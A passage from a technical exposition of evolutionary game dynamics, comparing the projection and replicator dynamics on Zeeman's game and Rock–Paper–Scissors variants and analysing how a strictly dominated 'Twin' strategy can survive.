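The game also differs from one with an interior ESS because it has a second equilibrium that attracts nearby states. Strategy 1 earns 0 against itself, while strategies 2 and 3 earn −3 and −1 against it, so the state where everyone plays strategy 1 is a strict equilibrium and attracts nearby states. A random-matching game with an interior ESS cannot have another equilibrium like this, because it is strictly contractive. Zeeman proves that the replicator dynamic also converges to an interior ESS from every interior state.

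The third Nash equilibrium, (4/5, 0, 1/5), is unstable. Under the projection dynamic, a curve runs from it across the triangle to (0, 0.89, 0.11) and separates the populations that end up on strategy 1 from those that reach the even mixture. Solving the equations shows that about 24% of the triangle lies on strategy 1's side and 76% on the mixture's. In Zeeman's chemical interpretation, adding three chemicals to a solution in the right order lets all three survive, while adding them in the wrong order leaves only one.

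The game is correctly attributed to Zeeman, whose 1980 paper presents it as Example 1, though some writers cite later sources. *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point* (Chen, Yi and Ma, 2026), for example, cites Bomze's 1983 classification of three-strategy games and a 1998 textbook by Hofbauer and Sigmund. Taylor and Jonker (1978) had already published a stable state that fails the ESS condition, and Zeeman added the competing attractor.

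Chen and colleagues derive a matrix test for an interior ESS with any number of strategies. They use Zeeman's game to show that an equilibrium that fails the test can still be stable under the replicator dynamic, and they say that such cases need further research. The eigenvalues usually determine local stability.

### Two cycles on which the rules disagree

The two dynamics agree to first order at the even mixture, apart from speed, so any disagreement must come from equilibria away from the centre. Unequal versions of Rock–Paper–Scissors have such equilibria.

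In a *jackpot cycle*, Paper earns 6 when it beats Rock, every other win earns 1, every loss earns −2, and ties earn 0. With the strategies in the order Rock, Paper, Scissors, the rows of the payoff matrix are (0, −2, 1), (6, 0, −2) and (−2, 1, 0). The only Nash equilibrium is (7, 12, 22)/41, where every strategy earns −2/41.

The payoff matrix has a zero diagonal and its nine entries add up to 2, so the two eigenvalues under the projection dynamic add up to −2/3. They are −1/3 ± 3.68i. Each lap around the equilibrium takes 1.7 units of time and reduces a small deviation to 57% of its size.

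For the replicator dynamic, the sum of the two eigenvalues at an interior equilibrium is the share-weighted average of the payoff matrix's diagonal entries minus the equilibrium payoff. Here the sum is 2/41, which is positive, so the equilibrium is unstable. Each cycle around it takes about 6 units of time and enlarges a small deviation by 16%.

In a *penalty cycle*, every win pays 2, Scissors loses 6 to Rock, and the other losses cost 1. The rows are (0, −1, 2), (2, 0, −1) and (−6, 2, 0), and the equilibrium is (7, 22, 12)/41, where everybody earns 2/41. This is the jackpot cycle with the sign of every payoff reversed and Paper and Scissors swapped. Reversing the signs makes both dynamics run backwards in the interior, so the stability of the equilibrium changes under both.

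| | Gains | Losses | Projection | Replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackpot cycle | 6, 1, 1 (sum 8, product 6) | 2, 2, 2 (sum 6, product 8) | attracts every state | repels every other interior state |
| Penalty cycle | 2, 2, 2 (sum 6, product 8) | 6, 1, 1 (sum 8, product 6) | unstable | attracts every interior state |

The global entries for the replicator dynamic come from a theorem of Zeeman on three-strategy cycles, and those for the projection dynamic come from tracing solutions along the edges. In the jackpot cycle, a population that starts entirely on Rock moves towards Paper, and some players start using Scissors when Paper's share reaches 5/7, at t = 0.32. Rock's share falls to zero at about t = 0.51 and becomes positive again at about t = 1.17, from the state (0, 4/9, 5/9). The population then spirals in without touching an edge again. Solutions that reach another edge first also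 end in a spiral that stays in the interior.

In the penalty cycle, every solution that starts away from the equilibrium joins one closed orbit. This orbit runs partly along the Rock–Paper and Paper–Scissors edges, and each lap takes about 1.7 units of time.

### Sums, products and who meets whom

Any such cycle has exactly one interior equilibrium, and the product of the eigenvalues there is positive, so the sign of their sum determines stability. Under the projection dynamic, the sum is a third of the value of total losses minus total gains, so the equilibrium is asymptotically stable when total gains exceed total losses. If the totals are equal, strategy shares that start near the equilibrium circle it forever.

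Under the replicator dynamic, the sum is minus the equilibrium payoff. That payoff is a fraction with a positive denominator, 41 in both examples, and a numerator equal to the product of the gains minus the product of the losses. The equilibrium is therefore stable when the product of the gains is larger. In symmetric Rock–Paper–Scissors, 3w exceeds 3l exactly when w³ exceeds l³, so the two dynamics always give the same stability result.

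Products appear because the replicator dynamic works with percentage growth. Zeeman shows that multiplying a column of the payoff matrix by a positive number, as if each user of that strategy counted for more or fewer people, distorts the replicator solutions without changing their pattern. Each column of a cycle contains one gain and one loss, so the multiplication scales the product of the gains and the product of the losses by the same factor. It cannot change which product is larger, but it can change which sum is larger.

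Another way to see the disagreement is to ask how easily people move between each pair of strategies. Suppose that near the equilibrium people move from j to i at speed kᵢⱼ(Fᵢ − Fⱼ), with kᵢⱼ = kⱼᵢ > 0. For the projection dynamic with three strategies, every kᵢⱼ is 1/3. For the replicator dynamic, kᵢⱼ is x*ᵢx*ⱼ. Let Jᵢⱼ be the joint payoff when users of i and j meet, which in a cycle is the winner's gain minus the loser's loss. If ties pay nothing, the two eigenvalues add up to

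−(k₁₂J₁₂ + k₁₃J₁₃ + k₂₃J₂₃),

and the sign of their product is the same for all positive k.

In the jackpot cycle, the joint payoff is 4 when Rock meets Paper and −1 in each of the other two pairings. The projection dynamic weights the three pairings equally, so the sum is positive and the equilibrium is stable. The replicator dynamic gives more weight to the two pairings with negative joint payoffs, because both involve Scissors, which makes up more than half of the equilibrium population. Its weights are proportional to 84 for Rock and Paper, 154 for Rock and Scissors, and 264 for Paper and Scissors. Since 4 × 84 is less than 154 + 264, the weighted sum is negative and the equilibrium is unstable.

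Ross Cressman showed in 1997 that near an interior equilibrium every imitative dynamic, apart from degenerate cases, behaves like the replicator dynamic at a different speed, so the jackpot equilibrium is unstable under all of them. It is locally stable under the target projection dynamic, which matches the projection dynamic near any interior equilibrium.

Such disagreements do not arise at an interior ESS. The ESS condition covers moving people from j to i, so every joint payoff is positive and the eigenvalues have a negative sum whatever the weights. A lemma that W. G. S. Hines proved in 1980 gives the same result for any number of strategies and for every rule under which the population near the equilibrium moves in the direction that raises payoffs fastest, however the rule measures distance in each direction. Sandholm uses this lemma to explain why imitative dynamics converge to a regular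 ESS.

If z'Az is positive for some change z, at least one such rule makes the equilibrium unstable. An example is a rule that makes movement along z easy and movement in every other direction very difficult. The population then moves almost entirely along z, where each deviation raises the payoff to moving further, so the deviation grows.

In Zeeman's game, the rule need not be extreme to make the even mixture unstable. Users of strategies 1 and 3 have a joint payoff of −5 when they meet, compared with 3 for strategies 1 and 2 and 8 for strategies 2 and 3. If the other two weights stay at 1/3, their value in the projection dynamic, the even mixture becomes unstable once k₁₃ exceeds 11/15, which means that people move between strategies 1 and 3 more than 2.2 times as readily as between the other pairs.

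## A dominated strategy that keeps coming back: Rock–Paper–Scissors with a twin

A strategy is *strictly dominated* if some other strategy has a higher payoff at every state, whatever everybody else does. Viossat (2011) notes that avoiding such strategies is perhaps the most basic requirement of rational play. Since 1980, game theorists have studied which evolutionary dynamics meet this requirement.

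If a solution of the projection dynamic converges to a single state, that state is a Nash equilibrium, where nobody uses a dominated strategy. In a game with two strategies, a dominated strategy disappears in finite time, by the argument used for strict equilibria. With three strategies, a closed orbit must surround a Nash equilibrium in the interior of the triangle, but a game with a dominated strategy has no interior Nash equilibrium. A dominated strategy can therefore keep returning on a closed orbit only in a game with at least four strategies.

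### Falling differences and falling ratios

Suppose strategy j's payoff always exceeds strategy i's by at least d. Because of inflow–outflow symmetry, i then declines relative to j while every strategy is in use. The difference xᵢ − xⱼ falls at a rate of at least d under the projection dynamic, and the ratio xᵢ/xⱼ falls at a percentage rate of at least d under the replicator dynamic.

Only the falling ratio guarantees extinction. The ratio is at most its starting value times e^(−dt), and xⱼ is at most one, so xᵢ goes to zero. This argument works only if both strategies stay in use, which the replicator dynamic ensures. Akin proved this result in 1980.

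Two shares never differ by more than one, so xᵢ − xⱼ cannot keep falling forever, and the population must reach the boundary within 2/d units of time. If i and j are both still in use there, the difference keeps falling at the same rate. But if i has run out while j is still shrinking, xᵢ stays at zero and the difference rises. Under the projection dynamic, this is the only way a dominated strategy can gain share relative to the strategy that dominates it.

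### One lap with Twin

In 2006, Ulrich Berger and Josef Hofbauer introduced a game that repeatedly opens this gap, although they were studying the BNN dynamic. It adds a fourth strategy, Twin, to the bad version of Rock–Paper–Scissors (w = 2, l = 3). Twin is a copy of Scissors whose payoff is always 0.1 lower.

| | against Rock | against Paper | against Scissors | against Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
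| Rock | 0 | −3 | 2 | 2 |
| Paper | 2 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Scissors | −3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Twin | −3.1 | 1.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The only Nash equilibrium is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0). Sandholm and colleagues start a population close to equal shares of Rock, Paper and the Scissors–Twin pair, with 1% on Scissors and 32% on Twin. Scissors replaces Twin at the expected pace until Twin dies out. Then Twin comes back, and the population spirals outwards to a closed orbit on which Twin appears and disappears once per lap.

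Because payoffs are linear in the shares, the dynamic follows a single linear equation as long as the same strategies are included in the average. The orbit consists of eight pieces, each with its own linear equation. It starts at the point on the Rock–Paper edge where Scissors comes back into use, with 7/15 of the population on Rock and 8/15 on Paper.

| Strategies in use | Piece ends at time | State at the end (Rock, Paper, Scissors, Twin) | Scissors' lead over Twin | What ends the piece |
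|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, Paper, Scissors | 0.02 | (0.446, 0.553, 0.001, 0) | 0.001 | Twin returns |
| all four | 0.32 | (0, 0.575, 0.228, 0.197) | 0.031 | Rock runs out |
| Paper, Scissors, Twin | 0.42 | (0, 0.414, 0.314, 0.273) | 0.041 | Rock returns |
| all four | 0.66 | (0.259, 0, 0.403, 0.338) | 0.065 | Paper runs out |
| Rock, Scissors, Twin | 0.79 | (0.474, 0, 0.302, 0.224) | 0.078 | Paper returns |
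| all four | 1.00 | (0.705, 0.196, 0.099, 0) | 0.099 | Twin runs out |
| Rock, Paper, Scissors | 1.08 | (0.678, 0.322, 0, 0) | 0 | Scissors runs out |
| Rock, Paper | 1.25 | (0.467, 0.533, 0, 0) | 0 | Scissors returns |

Twin returns 0.016 units of time after Scissors, once the payoff to Scissors is 0.1 above the unweighted average. By then, less than a thousandth of the population plays Scissors. Both strategies stay in use for the next 0.98 units, and the difference between Scissors' share and Twin's grows at speed 0.1 throughout, whether the population is in the interior or on a face.

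Scissors loses this lead in the seventh piece. Most people now play Rock, so Scissors and Twin both have payoffs far below the average. Twin's share is already zero and cannot fall further, while Scissors' share falls at a rate of more than 1, erasing the lead of 0.099 in 0.08 units of time. Both shares are zero in the resulting state, (0.678, 0.322, 0, 0), so the two strategies start level when Paper becomes common again, even though Scissors is the better one.

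Twin's share peaks at 0.35 during the fourth piece and averages about 0.15 over the lap. Sandholm and colleagues give a peak of 0.359, but parts of their table match a game in which Twin gets −2.9 against Rock instead of the −3.1 they state. The figures above use −3.1. The orbit closes with either payoff.

### From a computed path to a theorem

Each piece has an explicit formula, but the time when one piece ends and the next begins generally does not. Sandholm and colleagues therefore had to compute the transition points numerically. How can a rounded calculation prove that an orbit closes exactly?

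They first bounded the error. They computed the end of each of the first seven pieces to 16 decimal places, so each rounding error is at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The earlier bound on how fast two solutions can separate, with K about 5.72 in this game, implies that the seven errors together move the path by less than 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ by the time Scissors runs out.

That alone would prove only that the population returns close to where it began. The second step uses the fact that solutions can merge. Once only Rock and Paper are in use, the population can move only along the edge between them, towards Paper. Every solution that lands on this edge between the Rock corner and the orbit's starting point must therefore pass through that starting point. The computed path lands well inside this stretch, so the true path also lands there and returns exactly to its start.

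The orbit is stable because solutions that start near it also land on this stretch of edge and so join it in finite time. Solutions cannot merge under a smooth dynamic, so a computed near-return would not so easily establish a stable periodic orbit there.

### How bad can the copy be?

A disadvantage of 0.1 is small in a game whose payoffs range from −3 to 2, but Twin can survive with a much larger one. If Twin stayed unused, a population away from equilibrium would join the closed orbit of the three-strategy game. On that orbit, the payoff to Scissors exceeds the plain average by up to 1.70, with the largest gap just before Rock runs out. Twin comes back into use whenever its payoff exceeds the average, so it returns each time around the orbit if its disadvantage relative to Scissors is less than 1.70.

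Twin's share shrinks as its disadvantage grows. If Twin's payoff is a full unit below that of Scissors, solving the equations piece by piece gives a closed orbit on which Twin's share peaks at about 8% instead of 35%. With a disadvantage above 1.70, Twin never re-enters the three-strategy orbit.

### Players who keep score

A small change in what people remember removes the effect. In the score-based rules described earlier, players add up the payoffs each strategy would have earned and turn these total scores into probabilities. *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization* (Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, 2014) studies these rules in continuous time. In the version closest to the projection dynamic, a player uses the mixture of strategies nearest to the list of scores. A strategy's probability is then its score plus a constant common to all strategies, or zero if that sum is negative.

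When Scissors and Twin are both in use, their probabilities differ by exactly the difference between their scores. Twin is therefore in use only when the probability of Scissors exceeds Scissors' lead in score. If the scores start equal, this lead is t/10 at time t, because Scissors earns 0.1 more than Twin per unit of time, whether or not anybody plays it. At t = 5, Twin is in use only when the probability of Scissors is above 1/2. From t = 10 onwards, the lead is at least 1, which no probability can exceed, so Twin is never used again.

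The starting scores affect when Twin disappears, but not whether it does. If Twin starts 3 points ahead of Scissors, Scissors needs up to 40 units of time to lead by one point. In general, a dominated strategy's probability is at most c − δt, where δ is the smallest payoff difference between it and the strategy that dominates it, and c depends on the starting scores. This bound holds whatever the opponents do, even if they use quite different rules.

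The speed of extinction depends on the rule that turns scores into probabilities. The rule that leads to the replicator dynamic makes probabilities proportional to exponentials of the scores. The bound is then e^(c − δt), so a dominated strategy never quite reaches zero. Starting from equal scores, Twin takes 46 units of time to fall to a hundredth of the share of Scissors. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm point out that one can choose the rule to produce a desired speed of extinction.

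The nearest-mixture rule differs from the projection dynamic only because it keeps track of unused strategies' scores, which can't be determined from the shares. Two players who both have probabilities (0.678, 0.322, 0, 0) may have very different scores for Twin, and one of them may never play it again.

### Why smooth rules also let Twin survive

The jump at the boundary explains how Twin survives under the projection dynamic, but dominated strategies can also survive under dynamics without such jumps. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011) begin *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics* with two families of rules, one containing the BNN dynamic and the other the Smith dynamic.

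Suppose first that Twin earns the same payoff as Scissors. The damping that makes these rules converge in zero-sum games then shrinks the gap between the two shares, at a percentage rate equal to the rate at which users of either strategy leave it. The damping still pushes the shares together when Twin's payoff is slightly lower, and Twin's share repeatedly exceeds 1/6 as the population circles the unstable equilibrium. By making the payoffs in the underlying cycle unequal, Hofbauer and Sandholm can replace 1/6 with any number below one half.

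They also computed how large Twin's disadvantage can be in a version in which wins pay 1 and losses cost 2.

| | BNN dynamic | Smith dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| Twin repeatedly reaches 10% if its disadvantage is at most | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Twin repeatedly reaches 5% if its disadvantage is at most | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Twin repeatedly reaches 1% if its disadvantage is at most | 0.22 | 0.66 |

Twin can survive a larger payoff disadvantage under the Smith dynamic than under the BNN dynamic, because Smith players compare Twin only with their current strategy, and a dissatisfied Rock or Paper player easily finds Twin an improvement. Under the BNN dynamic, Twin attracts players only if it earns more than the population's average payoff. Twin keeps coming back under the projection dynamic for any disadvantage below about 1.07, though its share is tiny near that limit.

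Hofbauer and Sandholm's main theorem covers every dynamic that meets four conditions:

- The speeds vary continuously (in the Lipschitz sense) with payoffs and shares.
- Positive correlation holds.
- Only Nash equilibria are rest points.
- Away from Nash equilibria, an unused strategy that is currently the best one gains users.

For each such dynamic there is a game in which a strictly dominated strategy's share stays above some positive number from most starting states. The proof starts from the same three-strategy game for every dynamic. Payoffs push the state outwards near the centre of the triangle, as in a coordination game, and inwards far from it. In the ring between, this direction turns gradually from outwards to inwards, so that no state there is an equilibrium. Any dynamic with positive correlation must enter the ring and keep moving inside it. The proof then adds an exact copy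 of one strategy and lowers the copy's payoff slightly.

The projection dynamic meets the last three conditions but not the first, continuity, so the theorem does not apply. The proof uses continuity to ensure that a strategy in use cannot run out in finite time, as Twin does on its orbit. The target projection dynamic meets all four conditions. Its speeds are continuous, and at any state that is not a Nash equilibrium, its target gives a positive share to an unused best strategy. Dominated strategies can therefore also survive under this dynamic in some games, even though its interior solutions never reach the boundary.

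### Which rules eliminate, and how securely

Two well-known kinds of rule do eliminate any strategy dominated by another single strategy. Under the best response dynamic, nobody switches to a dominated strategy, so its share shrinks as e^(−t). Under imitative dynamics that rank percentage growth rates by payoff, the ratio argument applies.

Hofbauer and Sandholm show that both results are fragile. They combine nine parts of the replicator dynamic with one part of the Smith dynamic in a Rock–Paper–Scissors game where a win pays 1 and a loss costs 1.1. Under this mixture, Twin survives even though it earns slightly less than Scissors. Adding a little noise to best responses has a similar effect. In the game with wins of 1 and losses of 2, Twin's share repeatedly comes close to 2/7 when the noise and Twin's disadvantage are both very small.

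Imitation alone doesn't guarantee that dominated strategies disappear either. In *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, Hofbauer and Weibull (1996) identify a condition called *convex monotonicity*. It requires that when a mixture of strategies earns a higher payoff than a given strategy, the mixture also has a higher average percentage growth rate. Dynamics that meet this condition eliminate all strictly dominated strategies from every interior starting state. If growth rates depend only on current payoffs and violate the condition, then in some games a dominated strategy survives from many starting states.

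Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, trace the survival of dominated strategies to rules that favour rare strategies. Standard imitation does not favour rare strategies, but some reasonable forms of imitation favour rare or common ones and let dominated strategies persist. They class the projection dynamic among the "innovative" dynamics, under which unused strategies may appear. Between Scissors and Twin, the projection dynamic favours the rarer strategy only at the boundary, where the rarer one has stopped shrinking but the more common one is still shrinking.

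### Does survival count against the projection dynamic?

Anyone who notices that the payoff to Scissors is always 0.1 higher than the payoff to Twin should stop using Twin. Hofbauer and Sandholm accept this, but they doubt that people in large, complicated games will reliably notice. To recognise a dominated strategy, people must compare it with the right alternative at every state, but Hofbauer and Sandholm's rules describe people who look only at current payoffs.

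This defence is convincing when the disadvantage is small. At the end of the orbit's third piece, a Paper player gains 2.49 by switching to Twin and 2.59 by switching to Scissors, so somebody who considers one alternative at a time has good reason to accept Twin. The loss from playing Twin instead of Scissors is also small, about 0.015 per person, because on average 15% of the population plays Twin.

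The defence weakens as Twin's disadvantage grows. When Twin's payoff is a full unit lower than Scissors', people have much more reason to notice, yet the projection dynamic still brings Twin back to 8% on every lap. This prediction assumes that a population that has abandoned both strategies remembers nothing about them. That may be reasonable for a crowd with rapid turnover, such as visitors choosing routes in an unfamiliar city, but the score-based rule is more plausible for a fixed group of experienced players.

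Eliminating dominated strategies is also only a weak reason to prefer a rival dynamic. The replicator and best response dynamics both eliminate every strategy that another single strategy dominates, but they can still eliminate every strategy used in a game's only Nash equilibrium. Viossat (2012), in *Game dynamics and Nash equilibria*, constructs a seven-strategy game whose only Nash equilibrium mixes three strategies equally. From almost every starting state, the replicator dynamic eliminates all three, and the population ends up cycling among others. The same happens under the best response dynamic in a six-strategy game.

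To distinguish between these explanations in a laboratory, experimenters could add a slightly worse copy of Scissors to the unstable games that groups at Purdue and Santa Cruz played. If players respond only to current payoffs, the copy should return on each lap, as often in late periods as in early ones. If they track what each strategy would have earned so far, the copy should appear only on laps where Scissors becomes very common, then on fewer of those laps, and finally on none.
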